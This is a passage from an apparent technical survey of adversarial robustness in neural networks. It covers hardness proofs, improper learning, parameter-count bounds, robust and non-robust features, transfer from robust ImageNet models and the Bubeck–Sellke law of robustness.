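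Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a gap in this construction. The key lets the classifier recognise an unaltered output but not repair an altered one, so the fast classifier has to undo the attack by trying every combination of bits that the attacker might have changed. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 500,000 combinations of two bits but more than $10^{23}$ combinations of ten. The classifier is therefore fast only if the attacker can change a small, fixed number of bits. Whether a fast classifier could handle larger changes appears to depend on open problems in number theory.

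Degwekar and colleagues avoided the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can recover a message after someone has altered part of it. Their inputs have the form

$$\text{class 0: } \big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big) \qquad \text{class 1: } \big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, 1-F_k(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is a random string and $F_k$ is a function with a secret key $k$, whose one-bit outputs look random to anyone without the key. An ordinary classifier reads the first bit. If the attacker erases that bit, a classifier that knows the key can still decode the message, compute $F_k(x)$ and check whether the last bit matches. This works even if the attacker changes an eighth of all the bits. A learner without the key has to predict $F_k$, and cannot do better than chance in any reasonable time. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which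 are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

In another task, a learner can pick up enough from the examples to generate new, correctly labelled inputs of both classes, but it cannot learn a robust classifier. This suggests that a model that can produce perfect examples of safe and unsafe code might still fail against an attacker. The result for this task rests on a stronger assumption, and the task's fast robust classifier tolerates fewer changes, on the order of the square root of the number of bits.

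A larger network would not help with any of these hard-to-learn tasks. A small program can compute the robust classifier, and the proofs cover every learner that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), whatever size of network it trains in that time.

Degwekar and colleagues argue that natural tasks are probably not like this, because they also prove a converse. If a task has a fast robust classifier that no fast learner can find, then the task itself yields a one-way function. They would find it very surprising if classifying photographs yielded cryptography. Their optimistic reading is that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn it, which researchers have not yet discovered.

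This argument is weaker because the converse applies only if one efficient attack defeats every learner, as erasing the first bit does in these tasks. An attack such as PGD computes its changes separately for each network. A natural task could be hard to learn robustly only because each classifier has its own weak points, and the converse would not cover that case.

### When a learner has to leave its class of models

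Adversarial training searches only among networks of one fixed architecture. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked whether such a search can fail even if some network of that architecture is perfectly robust and data is unlimited.

Their answer uses the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points, some member of the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. They can separate the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but they can't shatter any set of four points. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the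 other pair.

A proper learner always outputs a member of the class being learned, while an improper learner may output any classifier. For ordinary accuracy, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a proper learner can learn any such class by choosing the member with the fewest errors on the training examples.

Montasser and colleagues proved that this fails for robust accuracy, even for a class whose VC dimension is at most 1. Take 300 points far enough apart that the regions the attacker can reach from them do not overlap. Each classifier in the class answers $+1$ everywhere except at 100 single spots, its flaws, where it answers $-1$. Each of its flaws lies within the attacker's reach of a different one of the 300 points, and no two classifiers share a flaw. If the correct answer is always $+1$ and the data comes only from the 200 points around which one particular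 classifier has no flaws, that classifier is perfectly robust.

After 100 training examples, the learner has seen at most 100 of the 200 points. It can choose a member with no flaws near those points, but all 100 of that member's flaws must then lie near points the learner has not seen. On average, at least 50 of these flaws lie near points that occur in the data, so the attacker succeeds on about a quarter of inputs or more. More examples would solve this version of the task, but Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into a single class, which still has a VC dimension of at most 1. No number of examples is enough for a proper learner to learn this combined class robustly.

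An improper learner could choose the classifier that outputs $+1$ everywhere. This classifier is perfectly robust and simpler than any member of the class, so choosing a classifier from outside the class doesn't always mean choosing a larger one.

The general method that Montasser and colleagues propose does produce a larger classifier, a majority vote among members of the class. The learner takes many small subsets of the training examples and, for each, finds a member of the class that is robust on it. It then adds some of these members to the vote one at a time, choosing each to be right on altered inputs that the earlier ones got wrong, until the vote is right on every permitted alteration of every training example. Because each member depends on only a few examples, the vote also generalises to new inputs. The method works for every class of finite VC dimension and every attacker.

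The number of examples that the proof requires can be exponential in the VC dimension. It grows with the product of the VC dimension $v$ and the dual VC dimension, which can approach $2^{v+1}$. For $v = 10$, the product could reach about 20,000, although for linear classifiers it would be on the order of 100. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates the result with the same exponential worst case. The analysis counts only examples and assumes that the learner can find a robust member for each subset, which may be computationally hard.

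A neural network may therefore need to be larger to learn a robust solution from data, even if a small network could represent one. A class of small networks might contain a robust network that no learner can identify from data, while a learner can still construct a robust vote among several networks, which is itself a larger network.

Montasser and colleagues also consider an attacker with a limited list of $k$ options for each input, such as a code author choosing among $k$ possible comments. In an earlier analysis by other researchers, the number of examples needed was roughly proportional to $k \log k$, while for the majority vote it grows roughly with $\log k$. If the list grew from a thousand comments to a million, the first number would rise 2,000-fold and the second would about double.

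### Network size that grows exponentially with the input

None of the results so far gives a size for an ordinary neural network. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, do, for data in which every input of one class is at least a distance $2\varepsilon$ from every input of the other. They cite earlier measurements which suggest that the classes in real image datasets are usually much further apart than the attacker's limit. A robust classifier then always exists, because a program can measure which class's inputs are nearer:

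$$f^*(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B) - \mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A) + \mathrm{dist}(x,B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ each contain all possible inputs of one class. The function changes smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\varepsilon$, but a network of moderate size may still be unable to represent it.

A network needs at most about $Nd$ parameters, apart from logarithmic factors, to be robust on $N$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each. Li and colleagues build such a network by giving each positive training example its own detector, which takes roughly $d$ parameters and measures an input's distance from that example. The detector's output is high within the attacker's reach and close to zero further away. The network adds up the detectors' outputs and outputs $+1$ if the total is high enough. They also prove that some datasets require at least about $\sqrt{Nd}$ parameters.

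Li and colleagues prove that robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters exponential in $d$, even when a flat boundary separates the two classes, so a linear classifier is enough for standard accuracy. The proof uses a task similar to Nakkiran's second one. The inputs lie on a grid with $K$ positions along each of the first $d-1$ coordinates, where $K$ is about $1/(2\varepsilon)$. Each of the $K^{d-1}$ grid positions has an arbitrary label, and the last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for one label and slightly below it for the other.

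A linear classifier uses the last coordinate. The attacker sets it to 1/2, so the classifier has to determine the label from the position instead. A network with few parameters can produce only a limited number of labellings, because its VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters. There are $2^{K^{d-1}}$ possible labellings, so for some of them even a classifier that is right on 90% of positions needs exponentially many parameters. The argument holds however small the attack limit is, and for any type of model with the same bound on its VC dimension.

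Withstanding attacks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures may take far fewer parameters than withstanding them on every picture a network could be given. This weakens the case that the wide CIFAR-10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had enough parameters. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks fail against attacks on new pictures because they have too few parameters. That can't be the whole explanation, since extra training pictures alone made the house-number classifiers of Carmon and colleagues more robust.

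### Whether real data escapes the bound

The inputs in a real dataset fill only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Most settings of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image look like static, and the ones that look like handwritten digits differ in a few ways, such as slant, thickness and shape. Mathematicians describe such data as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with a small number $k$ of dimensions inside the larger space of $d$ dimensions. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network compressed MNIST digits from 784 numbers to about 10. If the required size of a robust classifier doubled with each dimension, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{236}$ over 784 dimensions, but by a factor of 1,024 over 10.

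For data on a manifold, Li and colleagues prove that a size roughly exponential in $k$ is enough (with $k$ multiplied by a logarithmic factor in $d$), and that some tasks do require a size exponential in $k$. Their formulas give an idea of the scale for a two-class task with MNIST's 60,000 training digits. Take classes at least 1/16 apart and an attacker's limit of about 1/64, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all unstated constants set to 1 and logarithmic multipliers dropped, the formulas give these numbers of parameters:

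| The network has to be robust on | Some tasks need at least | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| the training digits | 7,000 | 47 million |
| new inputs, with no manifold | $10^{157}$ | $10^{1416}$ |
| new inputs on a 10-dimensional manifold | 20 | $10^{217}$ |

The proof that a robust network must be impossibly large no longer applies if the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. That doesn't prove a practical one exists, because $10^{217}$ parameters are as infeasible as $10^{1416}$. For almost any network size, the theory doesn't establish whether a network of that size can be robust on data like MNIST.

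The arbitrary labels in the hard task are another reason to doubt that the bound applies to real data. With these numbers the grid has about $10^{943}$ positions, and the label at one position gives no information about the labels at its neighbours. No training set could cover them all, so a learner would fail for lack of data long before it failed for lack of parameters. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar link for networks with two layers. On some data, a task that takes a width of $W_0$ units to represent takes at least on the order of $W_0$ examples to learn. Real classes have regularities that let people and networks generalise from far fewer examples than this grid would require, and the same regularities may let a smaller network be robust.

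However, the result for manifolds assumes a weaker attacker than usual. Li and colleagues count an altered input only if it also lies on the manifold, so the attacker may turn one plausible image of a digit into another but may not add faint static. In the standard threat model, the attacker can change every pixel independently, which nearly always moves the image off the manifold.

A program could in principle counter such attacks by first replacing each input with the nearest point on the manifold. If the attacker moved the input by at most $\delta$, the nearest point is at most $\delta$ from the altered input, and so at most $2\delta$ from the original. A classifier that withstands changes of up to $2\delta$ along the manifold would then withstand any change of up to $\delta$. Rounding does this in Nakkiran's first task, where the possible inputs are lists of $+1$ and $-1$ and the nearest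 one is easy to find. For photographs, nobody has a formula for the manifold, and the theorem of Li and colleagues gives no upper limit on the size of the network needed to find the nearest point on it.

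## From 2018: what robust training does to a model's internal features

Much of the evidence that robust models contain more general representations comes from researchers at MIT. They began in 2018 with the narrower question of why adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. They concluded that an attacker can reverse some of the cues that make a classifier accurate.

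### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, illustrate this with an artificial task. It has two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first coordinate of each input usually equals the label, and each of the other $d$ coordinates leans very slightly towards it:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

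Suppose $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.04$. A single weak coordinate has the right sign only about 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is centred on $0.04y$ with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is wrong only about once in 30,000 inputs. But an attacker who can move each coordinate by 0.08 can shift that centre to $-0.04y$, which makes the sign of the average almost always wrong. The same attack barely affects the first coordinate, so a classifier that uses only that coordinate is right on 95% of inputs with or without an attacker.

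Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can have both advantages. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$ when the attacker's limit is at least $2\eta$. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones.

The proof uses the 5% of ordinary inputs whose first coordinate is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak coordinates on at least four fifths of these inputs. An attacker can take an input whose first coordinate is correct and reverse its weak coordinates, which makes it look exactly like one of these inputs from the other class. The classifier again follows the weak coordinates, which are now wrong.

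More data or a larger network would not help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier. In the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough examples give a classifier that is both accurate and robust. (Nakkiran's alternative account of the trade-off puts it down to the kind of classifier that researchers use.)

Photographs may not resemble this task, since people still recognise the altered pictures. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile cues that people ignore. They also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy on unaltered pictures when there are few training examples, particularly on MNIST. This benefit shrank as the training set grew, and robust networks eventually became less accurate on such pictures than ordinary networks.

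Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the trade-off by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{standard error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary. In the artificial task, averaging the weak coordinates gives almost no standard error but a boundary error near 100%. Using only the first coordinate gives a standard error of 5% and no boundary error. Zhang and colleagues designed the TRADES variant of adversarial training to balance the two errors.

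### Training sets with only robust or only non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the same two kinds of cue in photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robustly useful if it remains so under attack:

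$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second test for every $\gamma$ is non-robust. In the artificial task, an attack of size 0.08 lowers the usefulness of the first coordinate from 0.90 to 0.82. The scaled average of the weak coordinates is more useful, at about 0.97, but it is non-robust because the same attack lowers its usefulness to $-0.97$. A reassuring comment in the code-review example is also a non-robust feature.

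To build a training set of robust features, Ilyas and colleagues used the penultimate layer of an adversarially trained network. This layer holds the values that the network combines into its final answer. For each training picture, such as one of a dog, they picked another at random, such as one of a ship. They changed the ship picture's pixels step by step until the layer's values nearly matched those for the dog, and labelled the result "dog". The new picture contained the features of the dog that the robust network used. Anything the network ignored came from the random picture, so it was unrelated to the label.

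They then trained new networks on these pictures without an attacker. The new networks were accurate on the original test pictures and somewhat resistant to attacks, though they did less well than the network that had supplied the features. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the training set using a network trained without an attacker, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new networks had a different architecture, so the pictures probably did not just encode the first network's parameters.

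In this experiment, removing cues produced robustness without a larger network or more pictures. But Ilyas and colleagues first had to train a robust network to find out which cues to remove, so the experiment doesn't show that robustness requires few resources.

For the opposite test, they made small adversarial changes to each picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat", because the picture's only cat features were faint and non-robust. They chose the new classes at random in one version of the dataset and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every dog in the second version became a "cat". They trained new networks on each version and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures from CIFAR-10 and from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad classes such as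 dog and bird.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% and 11%. The last row is the most informative because the visible shapes there point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned to recognise dogs by their shape would label every unaltered dog "cat". The networks must instead have learned the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats.

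The random version is weaker evidence. Ilyas and colleagues note Gabriel Goh's finding that a small amount of its accuracy could come from robust features that the changes accidentally introduced.

Some adversarial examples don't depend on such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed attacks from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a model's particular parameters. A model that has stopped using fragile cues may therefore still have weak points in its parameters.

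### Rebuilding and editing pictures

Ignoring fragile cues is different from having a richer representation. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, argued that robust networks have both. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and again used the penultimate layer as the network's representation $R(x)$. Starting from one picture $x_1$, they searched for a change that would give it the same representation as a second picture $x_2$:

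$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

With an ordinary network, a small change to the first picture was enough to make its representation nearly identical to that of the second, and the altered picture still looked like the first. With a robust network, matching the representations took a change much larger than the limit used in training, and the altered picture came to look like the second. The effect of adversarial training therefore extends well beyond the small region around each training picture.

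Engstrom and colleagues also increased one value of the representation at a time and looked at how the picture changed. In robust networks, many values corresponded to something recognisable, such as stripes or red limbs, which the researchers could add to a photograph. In ordinary networks, the same procedure usually produced patterns that were meaningless to people.

They call the robust features "general" because the reconstructions also worked for pictures of classes absent from the training data and for artificial patterns. This shows that the representation keeps visible information about unfamiliar pictures, but not whether that information helps with another task. Most of the evidence is example pictures that the reader judges by eye.

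### Transfer to new tasks

Transfer learning, which means training a network on one large dataset and then adapting it to another task, tests usefulness directly. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They adapted these to twelve other image datasets, both by fitting a simple linear classifier to the unchanged representation and by retraining the whole network. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test pictures for seven of the datasets.

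| New task | Fixed representation: ordinary | Fixed: robust | Whole network retrained: ordinary | Retrained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Car models | 44.5% | 51.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
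| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

With the fixed representation, the robust networks did at least as well on all twelve datasets, although three of the differences were under 0.3 points. Retraining the whole network reduced the advantage to about 0.5–3 points on eight datasets and removed it on the other four. Robust networks were also better starting points for detecting and outlining objects.

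The robust networks made these gains despite being less accurate on ImageNet. In one comparison of two networks with the same architecture, the ordinary one classified 73.7% of ImageNet images correctly and the robust one 56.8%. After retraining on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network reached 96.1% and the robust one 97.3%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, even though adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy.

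The advantage was largest when the new task had few training images. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks to six datasets in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), retraining only the last few layers. The robust network in the next table was trained against image changes of up to 3 in l-2 norm. The last column shows a network whose layers were all trained from scratch on the new task.

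| New task | Training pictures | Ordinary | Robust | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 400 | 66.8% | 71.7% | 12.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.4% | 95.9% | 94.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 400 | 37.3% | 62.0% | 19.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 73,257 | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 400 | 52.5% | 71.7% | 13.1% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 60,000 | 98.1% | 98.4% | 99.0% |

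When fine-tuned on 400 images of house numbers, a robustly pretrained network scored almost 25 points higher than one with standard pretraining. Its advantage shrank to less than one point on the full dataset, where a network trained from scratch did better than both.

### How strong the training attack should be

The best limit for the simulated attacker depends on the new task. Salman and colleagues found that an l-2 limit of 3.0 worked best for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100. An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a limit of 3.0 allows every value to change by about 2 out of 255. For the other ten datasets, the best limits were about ten times smaller. The comparison therefore uses different robust networks for different tasks.

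Salman and colleagues suggest that the best attack limit for training depends on how much a task relies on fine detail. In the extreme case, the brightness of a single pixel might determine the class. If the difference in brightness is smaller than the attack limit, a robust network has learned to ignore the information that the task needs. CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so even when enlarged to ImageNet size they contain little fine detail for a network to ignore. To test this explanation, the researchers shrank the pictures in all twelve datasets to CIFAR size and enlarged them again. The other datasets then showed almost the same pattern as CIFAR, although Salman and colleagues do not regard the question as settled.

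The six datasets that Utrera and colleagues used all consist of such small pictures, so their large gains may be partly due to resolution. In a separate test on low-resolution copies of a photograph collection, their robust network scored 83.7% and the ordinary one 79.1%. Resolution cannot explain all the gains from robust training, because Salman and colleagues also found gains of 6 to 7 points on detailed photographs of aircraft and cars when they used a weak training attack and a fixed representation.

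Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR calls for unusually strong training attacks, while Utrera and colleagues report that weaker ones work better on CIFAR than on their other datasets. These findings appear to conflict, probably because the two groups compared different ranges. Utrera and colleagues used l-infinity limits of 4/255 and 8/255, which allow changes with l-2 lengths of up to about 6 and 12. Both results are consistent with a best l-2 limit near 3 or below. Training against 8/255 was harmful for CIFAR-100, where the robust network reached 76.1% with all the training pictures and the ordinary one reached 78.5%.

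Some of the benefit may come from smoothing rather than resistance to an attacker. Utrera and colleagues found that a network trained with random noise also transferred better than an ordinary one, though less well than an adversarially trained one. Training against a one-step attack was almost as good as training against a twenty-step one.

### Whether robustness makes representations general

The robust networks did better on new tasks despite being less accurate on the original one, which is some evidence that their representations were general. But these networks had already learned 1,000 classes of photograph, and all the new tasks were image tasks too. The results suggest that adversarial training makes a broad visual representation easier to reuse, but they don't show that a network trained only to recognise digits would acquire a broad representation by becoming robust.

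The effect of robust training on a model's features also depends on the threat model. Engstrom and colleagues explain their results by noting that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a network that has to ignore them too will rely on features closer to those people use. This argument does not apply to every kind of attack. For example, a model that reviews code can resist misleading comments by ignoring all comments, without understanding the code any better.

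Adversarial training also does not always make a network use more of the available evidence. On the artificial datasets of Shah and colleagues, it did not lead networks to combine the simple cue with the complex ones, although doing so would have widened the margin between the classes and made the networks more robust.

Utrera and colleagues found some evidence that robust networks rely less on texture and more on shape. On ImageNet pictures with altered textures, their robust network scored 20.1% and the ordinary one 11.4%. After retraining on such pictures, the robust network scored 64.2% and the ordinary one 36.1%. Shape is probably useful for more visual tasks than any one texture is, but relying less on texture might hurt performance on a task such as identifying fabrics.

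### Whether robust networks resemble one another

If robust training led every network to the same features, that would suggest the features come from the task rather than from a particular network design. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tested this across different architectures in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. Two networks can appear similar only because the features they use tend to occur together in pictures. For example, if one network responds to wings and another to beaks, both will respond to most birds. Jones and colleagues therefore rebuilt pictures to contain only the features one network used, much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and compared the networks on those pictures.

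By this measure, ordinary networks of different architectures were much less alike than earlier methods had suggested, but their similarity rose with robustness. *A better index of similarity*, Jones's summary of the work, adds that a more robust network also became more similar to non-robust networks. Jones and colleagues found that this overlap was asymmetric, as would be expected if robust networks used a smaller set of features and ordinary networks used those features along with many others.

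*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compares networks by their shared invariances, the changes to a picture that leave both networks' representations the same. Adversarial training increased shared invariances across architectures, and between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100. But two networks can share more invariances because both ignore more of the picture, so the result is as consistent with robust networks having fewer features as with their having richer ones.

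*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) confirmed the similarity in specific settings but found inconsistent results across datasets. The networks' answers did not become more alike as robustness increased. The differences arose in the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer, and retraining that layer made the answers more similar. This suggests that the networks' internal representations were more alike than their answers.

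### Attacks that carry over between robust networks

Shared features could also help an attack on one model succeed against another. An attacker who cannot inspect a model can train a substitute, construct adversarial examples for it and try them on the real model. Ilyas and colleagues had linked the success of such attacks to shared non-robust features. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that robust networks make better substitutes than ordinary ones.

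They adversarially trained 36 image networks of different architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. The main test used 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 out of 255. The table shows how often the targets still classified the pictures correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

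| Substitute | Robust target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust target models withstood attacks built on ordinary substitute models fairly well but did badly against attacks built on robust ones. Awad and colleagues infer that adversarial training leads networks to learn similar robust features, which an attacker can change in all of them at once.

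Mądry and colleagues had earlier observed the opposite, that attacks transfer less well between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones, and even less well when the networks are wide. The size of the attack may explain the difference, because Awad and colleagues allowed changes twice as large as the 8/255 limit that Mądry and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 networks. A large enough change can alter even robust features, and an attack that does so probably works on more networks than one that depends on the quirks of a single model.

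### Robust features that small networks fail to learn

Some robust features may be harder to represent than the fragile ones they replace, so a robust representation with fewer features may not need less capacity. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust networks for each of four architectures, using several training methods and random starting points, and counted the training pictures that all 60 networks of each architecture got wrong. The count was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones, 5,217 for the larger ResNet-18, and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, the largest of the four. Lee and Chung conclude that some pictures can only be classified robustly with features that the smaller networks cannot represent well.

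Their experiments also bear on whether a small network can copy a large robust one. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to match a robust teacher's answers on attacked pictures. A more robust teacher often failed to produce a more robust student, and sometimes produced a less robust one. Lee and Chung trace this to pictures that the teacher could classify confidently but the student could not learn. The student memorised irrelevant noise in them, which made it less robust on new pictures. A teacher that was unsure about those pictures did less harm.

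This is evidence that capacity limits which robust features a network can learn, though it doesn't prove that no small network could represent them. All 60 networks of an architecture might fail on the same picture because their training methods share a weakness. Lee and Chung's mathematical analysis doesn't prove that small networks can't represent robust features either, because it assumes that the student can't detect one of them.

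## From 2020: the law of robustness, which ties smoothness to parameter count

The proofs that a robust classifier can need exponential size rely on tasks designed for the purpose. In 2020, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proposed a milder rule for ordinary random data: a small network that fits noisy labels must be steep somewhere, and a smoother one needs more parameters. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a version that covers nearly every kind of model.

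Steepness here means the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad\text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'.$$

Suppose a classifier labels inputs by the sign of a score with Lipschitz constant $L$, and a training input scores $+1$. An attacker has to move that input by at least $1/L$ to bring the score down to zero. A change of length 0.1 might be enough if $L$ is 10, but if $L$ is 1, the change must have length at least 1.

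### The conjecture and the theorem

The conjecture concerns networks with a single hidden layer of $m$ neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and applies a simple function to it, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the results. The training set consists of $n$ random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, each with a label of $+1$ or $-1$ chosen by coin toss. As Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, restates it, the conjecture is that, with high probability, every such network that fits the data has

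$$L \ge c\,\sqrt{n/m}$$

for some constant $c$. A smooth fit would therefore take about one neuron per training point, although far fewer neurons can produce a steep one.

A network with $m$ neurons has about $md$ parameters, so the same bound can be written as $\sqrt{nd/p}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. In this form Bubeck and Sellke extended it to deep networks and other models. Their theorem has three conditions:

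- The model has $p$ parameters of limited size, and its output changes smoothly as they change.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, or come from a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels contain some noise. Its level $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error that would remain even if the model knew the true average label for every input.

With high probability, every model in the class whose average squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$ then satisfies

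$$L \;\ge\; \text{const}\cdot\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions, with the constants set to 1, the bound works out as follows.

| Neurons | Parameters | Lipschitz constant at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The classical rule of thumb is that fitting $n$ points takes about $n$ parameters, as in the first row, but fitting them smoothly takes $d$ times as many. For a network with $D$ layers, the general bound is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$, which nearly disappears if the weights in each layer stay moderate.

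### Why a smooth function rarely fits random labels

Isoperimetry means that a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the inputs. Formally, for some constant $c$, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big] \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the function that returns one coordinate of a point has $L = 1$ and ranges from $-1$ to $+1$. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Values near $+1$ or $-1$ are therefore very rare in high dimensions.

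The proof first estimates the probability that one fixed function fits the data by chance. The function's average is at least 1 away from at least one of the labels $+1$ and $-1$, so by isoperimetry the function takes that value with probability only about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit the data, it must take that value on every training point with that label, which is roughly half of them.

With 10,000 points, 100 dimensions and $L = 5$, the rare value has a probability of about $e^{-4}$, or 2%. The chance of hitting it on all 5,000 points is $e^{-20{,}000}$, or about 1 in $10^{8{,}686}$. A class of functions would need at least that many members before one was likely to fit.

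The last step is to count the members. If each parameter is rounded to one of 1,000 values, a network with $p$ parameters can represent at most $1000^p$ functions. It then needs about 2,900 parameters to have that many. For $L = 1$, the rare value has a probability of $e^{-100}$, and the same calculation gives about 72,000 parameters. Making the function five times smoother takes 25 times as many parameters, which is the square-root law. (The absolute numbers are lower than $nd/L^2$ because that formula leaves out constants and logarithms.)

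The full proof also covers models that fit only part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke split each label into its true average and a random remainder. They show that a model's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs are correlated with the remainders. Any one smooth function varies too little to be likely to have that correlation, so a class of smooth functions must be very large to contain one that does.

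### Whether the weights have to be limited

The counting step works only if the parameters are limited in size, because a single number with unlimited digits could encode the labels of an entire dataset. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter. In 100 dimensions, it can fit at least three quarters of the labels on up to about $10^{28}$ random points with a Lipschitz constant on the order of 1,000, where the law would require about $10^{15}$. The network has far too many fixed connections to build, but it shows that the theorem needs the limit on parameter size.

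The original conjecture has no such limit, because it concerns networks with only two layers. Shmalo claims to have proved it, up to one logarithmic factor, for neurons whose response consists of straight-line segments. This includes the common ReLU neuron, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. For ReLU networks of width $m$ and data from a sphere or a Gaussian, the result is

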